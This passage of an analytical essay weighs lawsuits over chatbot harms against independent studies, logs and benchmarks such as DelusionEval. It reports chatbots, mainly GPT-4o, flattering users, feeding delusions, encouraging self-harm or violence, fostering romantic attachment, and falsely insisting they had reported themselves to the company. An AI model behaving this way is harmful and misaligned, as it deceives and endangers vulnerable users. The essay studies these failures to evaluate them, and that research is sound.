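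Law firms could give a rough idea of what lawyers filter out if they published figures on the people who contact them. For example, a firm that heard from 1,000 people and took 20 cases could report its reasons for refusing the other 980. Confidentiality would still allow it to publish totals without naming anyone.

### Few lawyers and one model

The same few legal organizations worked on most of the early chatbot suits. The November 2025 petition in the San Francisco Superior Court file states that Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project had six cases pending against Character.AI and seven against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project had also helped prepare the Raines' original complaint. These two organizations had therefore probably worked on all 13 suits that ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted that month.

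The docket has broadened since then, but by less than the number of suits suggests. Bernard and Hendrix write that Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four suits on 14 October 2026, after filing a dozen in California state courts. If nearly all of these 16 suits end up in the San Francisco proceeding, they will make up about half of its 33 or so cases.

A law firm that has pleaded sycophancy and memory as defects will ask new callers about flattery and how long they used the chatbot. The firm may turn away someone harmed in a different way, or that person may never call. Edelson PC (2026) tells website visitors that they may have a claim if a chatbot harmed them or a loved one through "suicide, violence, stalking, or copyright infringement". That list omits other harms, such as the end of a marriage after months of chatbot advice.

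All eight cases in the petition concern GPT-4o and harms from April 2025 on, which is some evidence against that model. But the lawyers wanted the cases to look alike, and ChatGPT was also by far the most popular chatbot. If two models fail equally often but one has ten times as many users, about ten times as many people will be injured using it. It may lead to more than ten times as many lawsuits, because lawyers can reuse their work.

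Lawsuits also lag behind the harms they concern. Megan Garcia sued almost eight months after Sewell Setzer died, the Raines sued after four and a half months, and Zane Shamblin's parents sued after three and a half. Other cases take much longer. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, reported in July 2026 on a new suit over GPT-4o, almost a year after OpenAI had released GPT-5. The plaintiff, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

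California generally allows two years to sue over an injury or death, so people could still be filing suits over harms from 2025 well into 2027. If few suits mention the newest models, that may only be because their users' families haven't yet found a lawyer, so it doesn't show that those models are safer.

### Many suits, fewer independent accounts

Bernard and Hendrix describe shared lawyers and identical passages among the eight state complaints of October 2026. A mistake in one complaint will therefore probably appear in several others, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from eight separate investigations.

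When n observations all have the same correlation ρ with each other, their average is only as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent observations. Eight observations with a correlation of 0.9 are about as informative as 1.1 independent ones. Nobody can assign an exact correlation to legal complaints, but it must be close to 1 for the passages they share. Parts that a state wrote from its own inquiries, such as Iowa's separate count on autonomous agents, deserve more weight.

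Politics and money also partly determined which states sued. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and that the states were following an approach that had won $942 million from Meta. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that Kentucky's outside firm had played a leading role in the opioid and social media cases. Texas filed its own suit in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. A state that hasn't sued may have as many injured residents as Texas but an attorney general with other priorities.

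Counting plaintiffs causes a similar problem because many can sue over the same chat log, so a researcher should count logs before lawsuits. Dozens of people and the government of British Columbia have sued over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but all their claims concern one person's conversations with ChatGPT. The estates of Suzanne Adams and her son have filed two suits over one chat log.

### How the suits spread to medical advice and violence

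Most of the suits in 2025 were about suicide or delusions. In 2026 lawyers began to bring cases about medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He alleges that the advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. In the epilepsy case, the parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive.

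Cases about violence became more common too. In a suit covered by Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026), James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he says it also fed her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. Like Suzanne Adams, he is an alleged victim of someone else's conversations with a chatbot. The state complaints also allege financial harm from poor tax advice.

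The lawsuits appear to shift from suicide to violence partly because the suits over violence were filed longer after the harm. The Florida State University shooting happened on 17 April 2025, six days after Adam Raine died, but Florida sued ten months later than his parents did. The shift may also have occurred because people started to trust chatbots with more serious medical questions, or because newer models became more willing to give detailed answers, but the filing dates can't confirm this.

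The other explanation is that lawyers learned what they could sue over. Garcia accused Character.AI in 2024 of practicing psychotherapy without a license, and the parents in the epilepsy case now accuse OpenAI of effectively practicing medicine without one. Judge Conway's decision to treat an app as a product had also shown lawyers that such a case could survive a motion to dismiss.

Coordination also makes smaller cases affordable. If Martin's sister shares the cost of experts and engineers' testimony with nine other families, and her lawyer's bill falls from $500,000 to $100,000, the damages needed to break even fall from $6 million to $1.2 million. Cases that a lawyer would have refused in 2025 then become worth filing, even if the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed.

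A researcher could separate these explanations by sorting the suits by conversation date instead of filing date and noting which model wrote each reply. If many of the medical suits concerned conversations from 2024 and early 2025, the lawyers would be the main explanation. The medical logs would also be useful because a neurologist can check a medication schedule against standard practice more easily than anyone can judge whether a chatbot was too affectionate.

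### Rare failures that a random sample would miss

Severe failures may be so rare that a random sample would probably miss them, but a lawsuit could still reveal them. If a chatbot encourages suicide in one conversation in a million, a researcher who reads 10,000 random conversations has about a 1% chance of finding even one example.

Finding no failures in a sample of 10,000 conversations would be only slightly reassuring, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users had one conversation a week, there would be about 210,000 failures a week.

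Relatives and lawyers look where something has already gone wrong, and they have found logs that a researcher with a random sample would probably have missed. Doctors similarly learn about rare side effects of drugs from reports of individual patients, and a drug company that dismissed every report as unrepresentative would be reckless. I think this is a good reason to take the logs seriously. One genuine log in which a chatbot talks a teenager out of seeking help is enough to justify fixing the chatbot, however often this happens. The rate matters more for deciding how urgent the fix is and whether a proposed fix would do more harm to other users than it prevents.

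But the docket doesn't reliably reveal severe failures either. The plaintiffs allege that these chatbots drew users away from their families. If a chatbot isolated a user completely, there might be nobody left to find the conversations, so the most effective manipulation of this kind could be less likely to lead to a lawsuit. In the formula, r would then be below 1. If r were 0.1, a behavior that occurred in 10% of crisis conversations would appear in only about 1% of the lawsuits. Coroners could find some of these users by checking for chatbot conversations after every suicide in a district, whether or not a relative asked.

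## Whether the same behavior appears outside litigation

Court records can't show how common a behavior is, so the plaintiffs' claims need checking against conversations and tests that lawyers didn't select. The three main allegations are that chatbots validate whatever users say, encourage self-harm, and draw users away from other people. Evidence from outside the lawsuits is now available on all three, though some of it comes from the people who sued.

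### Allan Brooks's full transcript

About a month before Allan Brooks sued OpenAI, a former OpenAI employee published an analysis of Brooks's whole conversation with ChatGPT, with Brooks's permission. The conversation was more than a million words long. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times article, gives its length as 300 hours over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day.

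The former employee was Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI. He ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness".

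These figures support Brooks's claim of sycophancy better than the quotations in his complaint do, because his lawyers didn't choose the messages. They would be more useful with a comparison. If the same classifiers marked as unwavering agreement 80% of the replies in a harmless conversation about redoing a kitchen, 85% would be unremarkable.

According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), ChatGPT's false claims to have reported itself were so insistent that Adler asked OpenAI whether it had gained that ability since he left. That insistence is easy to miss in excerpts. If the claims could make a safety researcher doubt what he knew, it is hard to call Brooks foolish for believing them.

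The full record also weakens one piece of evidence in the complaint. Brooks's lawyers quote a support agent who admitted to a critical failure in OpenAI's safeguards. Adler found that the company's replies to Brooks were mostly generic or irrelevant, with advice about personalization settings. The admission was therefore unusual and is weak evidence that OpenAI had understood what was happening to him.

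Adler isn't a neutral reader, because he had left OpenAI with a public warning about the industry's approach to safety. But anyone with the transcript can rerun the classifiers. The larger limitation is that his analysis covers one man, whose story drew attention because it was extreme.

### Nineteen logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 users' chat logs. The users or their relatives shared the logs because they considered the experience harmful. One of the users died by suicide.

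The researchers recruited some participants through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The study has ties to both sides of the litigation. The researchers thank Brooks for helping connect them with participants, and they received a gift and computing credits from OpenAI.

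Nobody in this group needed a lawyer or a large financial loss to be included, so the sample avoids two of the filters that determine which cases reach court, but not the others. The logs still had to survive, and somebody had to blame the chatbot, as people who join a support group like the one Michigan Public describes usually have already. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the sample can be used to study what happens during a delusional spiral but not to estimate how many users fall into one.

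The researchers sorted messages using 28 codes, each describing a behavior by the user or the chatbot. Six of the codes count as sycophancy. According to the paper's introduction, at least one of these six applied to more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, but the caption of the chart it cites gives an average across participants of more than 70%.

Both numbers sound worse than they are, because one of the six codes covers any reply that restates what the user has just said. Good listeners do that too, and this code alone applied to 36.3% of chatbot messages. It is more worrying that 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, which is very close to what Brooks alleges.

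A language model did the labeling, and the researchers checked its labels on 560 examples. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.566 between the model and the majority view of three human raters, and 0.613 among the raters themselves. Both values are respectable for such subjective judgments.

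The model's errors were mostly overcounts, though. Half of the checks used randomly chosen messages, and in those the model marked a behavior as present 49 times, while the human majority did so only 25 times. The sample is small and spread across all 28 codes, but it suggests that some of the study's percentages are too high.

The researchers checked messages about suicide more carefully. Two of them read all 81 user messages that the model had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven. With so few cases, the true rate of encouraging or facilitating self-harm could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%, and the uncertainty is even wider because one person may have written several of the messages.

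Chatbots did worse when users wrote about hurting other people, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of 82 cases. The paper's chart shows them encouraging it in 33.3%, while the text gives 17%, possibly because someone copied the discouragement figure by mistake. Moore and colleagues use the higher number in their online summary.

### Simulations built from reported cases

In a simulation, researchers can send the same messages to several chatbots, which they can't do with logs of real conversations. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases, including those of Adam Raine and Juliana Peralta. The cases covered addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, the researchers used GPT-5 to write five new scenarios for each of 24 combinations of age, sex and income,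 making 2,160 scenarios in all.

GPT-5 also wrote the simulated users' messages, in which the users became more distressed at each stage. Four models replied, and a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, rated whether each reply made harm more or less likely. It rated 37% of the replies as making harm more likely.

That average is a poor guide to any one chatbot's behavior, as a breakdown by model shows. The last column is calculated from each model's share of the harmful replies.

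| Model | Type | Replies judged to help | Replies judged to make matters worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI's commercial model | 87% | About 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google model that anyone can download | 57% | About 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta model that anyone can download | 44% | About 34% |
| Euryale | Version of a downloadable model, adapted by hobbyists and popular for role-play | 26% | About 60% |

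The worst results came from the kind of model least likely to lead to a lawsuit. GPT-4o wasn't among the four models tested, so the simulation can't confirm what ChatGPT wrote to Adam, but it shows that similar failures are common in chatbots from other developers.

Chatbots seem to handle an explicit statement about suicide better than behavior that only hints at it. GPT-5's replies made matters worse 21% of the time at the first stage of a crisis, when the signs were subtle, and 7% of the time at the fourth stage. In one scenario, a user described putting bills on automatic payment and leaving papers in a folder for a niece, and Gemma praised this as practical and brave.

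The grading has weaknesses. GPT-5-mini, the grader, may favor another OpenAI model. The researchers also gave it a description of each scenario that included the expected harmful outcome, which could make an innocent reply look reckless. They wrote the users' messages in advance, so a simulated user kept getting worse however good the advice was. No real people were involved, so "made matters worse" is only the grader's opinion of a reply.

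### What OpenAI has admitted and measured

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. A change in training had made the chatbot more flattering to ordinary users, which OpenAI blamed on its reliance on short-term user feedback. This is strong evidence of sycophancy because it doesn't depend on which users complained to a lawyer.

The problem began before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that Altman and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March, about a month before the release. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

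OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long chats, as Nolan notes, which is what the Raines allege.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentages of users who show signs of serious distress. The percentages are below, and the numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure Altman had announced earlier that month.

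| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly. Suppose 2 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis, and the detection system finds them all but also wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 of the others. It would report 0.07%, and most of the people it flagged would be false alarms.

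More importantly, the table describes users, not how ChatGPT responded to them. OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 reduced by 65% the rate at which replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards. It must have estimated the rate before and after the update to calculate this, but it published neither, so the fall could have been from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

OpenAI did publish scores on test conversations that it had chosen for their difficulty. The updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of those about suicide, compared with 77% for the version released in August. On psychosis and mania the score rose from 27% to 92%, and on emotional reliance from 50% to 97%. The August version was newer than GPT-4o, yet it failed almost three-quarters of the psychosis and mania tests.

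Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o found smaller gains, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Adler has warned that AI companies tend to publish analyses that make them look good, according to a Santa Clara University article on chatbot psychosis. I would therefore give more weight to the clinicians' results than to OpenAI's automated scores, although OpenAI published both.

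### Studies of ordinary conversations

Large studies of everyday chatbot use could supply the missing base rate, but the best-known ones mostly measure what people use chatbots for. Moore and colleagues report that Anthropic estimated 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were "affective", meaning people wanted emotional support, advice or companionship. OpenAI found that about 70% of consumer use of ChatGPT was unrelated to work.

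Neither figure measures how often a chatbot encourages a suicidal user. If 1% of the 1.2 million people in the first row of OpenAI's table received a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week, but at 0.01% it would be 120. Those rates call for very different responses, and we can't yet tell from public data which is closer to the truth.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that outsiders have to take the companies' reports at face value. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymized records of borderline cases as well as confirmed harms. That would help, but only a random sample, like the one the newspapers obtained in their copyright case, would show how often the behavior occurs.

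### Tests of newer models

Most researchers test a chatbot through its API, a connection meant for software developers, because this is cheaper than typing into the app. Kirgis and colleagues checked whether the two methods give the same results. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using the API and the chat website. Another model played a user with conspiracy theories, delusions or grand scientific ideas, and two research assistants graded the replies.

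On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behavior per turn as ChatGPT-5, after weighting for severity. ChatGPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API, so testing only the API would have made it look much worse than it was for ordinary users. When the researchers tested the same API model two months apart, its behavior reversed.

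The test used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which kept one conversation from influencing the next. This was a sensible control, but it left out the memory feature that the plaintiffs blame for much of the harm.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether newer models repeat the behavior in real logs. It gives newer models 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users in the same collection of harmful logs. A model reads the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. For the user's next message, the model again sees the original chatbot's replies instead of its own.

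This makes the test harder than normal use, because even a model that would have questioned a user's theory on the first day joins a conversation in which a chatbot has already been praising it. But the researchers picked stretches in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any model would look better than the original.

They gauged that second effect by rerunning GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. Its new replies were sycophantic 35.5% of the time, compared with 62.2% in the logs. The rerun is therefore the fairer baseline for judging newer models.

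| Behavior in the reply | Original logs | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 | Highest rate among the tested models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% | 37.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% | 70.0% (Grok 4.20) |
| Romantic or friendly attachment, and similar | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% | 53.4% (Grok 4.20) |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% | 11.6% (Grok 4.20) |

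The Grok results are for a version that doesn't reason step by step before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 graded all the replies, but the accuracy figures the researchers cite for the grading method come from the earlier study, in which a Google model did the labeling. The companies have released newer models since these tests.

### How each allegation holds up

Validation has the best support, from OpenAI's admission, complete logs and tests by several independent teams. It was very common in the logs of people who reported harm, but its rate in ordinary conversations is unknown. GPT-5.4 validates users much less than GPT-4o, though it still gave sycophantic replies to about one in five *DelusionEval* messages.

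Other companies' newer models vary in how safely they respond. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm things down. *SimAI* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was the riskiest of three models tested with 42 simulated users, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then Claude Opus 4.5. These differences support the plaintiffs' argument that a company can design a less sycophantic chatbot.

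Chatbots do encourage self-harm, but this appears to be much rarer, even in logs that people shared because something had gone wrong. The best available estimate is that chatbots encouraged self-harm in response to 9.9% of suicidal messages in the 19 logs, which probably overstates the rate among suicidal users in general. GPT-5.4 almost never facilitated harm in *DelusionEval*.

Newer models more often fail by leaving something out. Moore and colleagues found that replies to suicidal messages failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% when the model also saw 350 earlier messages. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's claim of over 95% reliability in long conversations, because the company's chart concerns requests for instructions, and a chatbot can refuse those while doing nothing to talk the user out of self-harm. The findings support the plaintiffs' claim that long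 conversations weaken safeguards, and show that the problem did not end with GPT-4o.

The evidence for relationship manipulation is more mixed. Chatbots clearly express attachment. In the 19 logs, they were 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest soon after a user had done so, and conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. This doesn't prove that the affection kept people talking, because users who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to flirt and to stay. The behavior persists in some newer models. In *DelusionEval*, relationship messages made up 27.0% of replies from Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 13.6% from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

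The more serious allegation is that chatbots turn users against their families, and there is little evidence of this outside litigation. The 28 codes include claims that the chatbot understands the user better than others do, but none covers advice to avoid a relative or keep a secret from one. 404 Media reports that Grok and Gemini isolated the simulated user, which is some support, but only from one simulated case. OpenAI treats attachment at the expense of real relationships as a failure and tests for it, but it hasn't published how often ChatGPT discourages a user from contacting someone.

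None of these studies tested Character.AI's characters either, so the allegations in Garcia's suit have less outside support than those against OpenAI. Euryale, the role-play model, is the closest substitute, and its poor results are a reason to investigate further.

Researchers could test the family allegation fairly cheaply. They could write a few hundred messages like the one in which Martin says he might phone his sister, and place each at the end of both a short conversation and a long one. They could then count how often each chatbot advises against the call.
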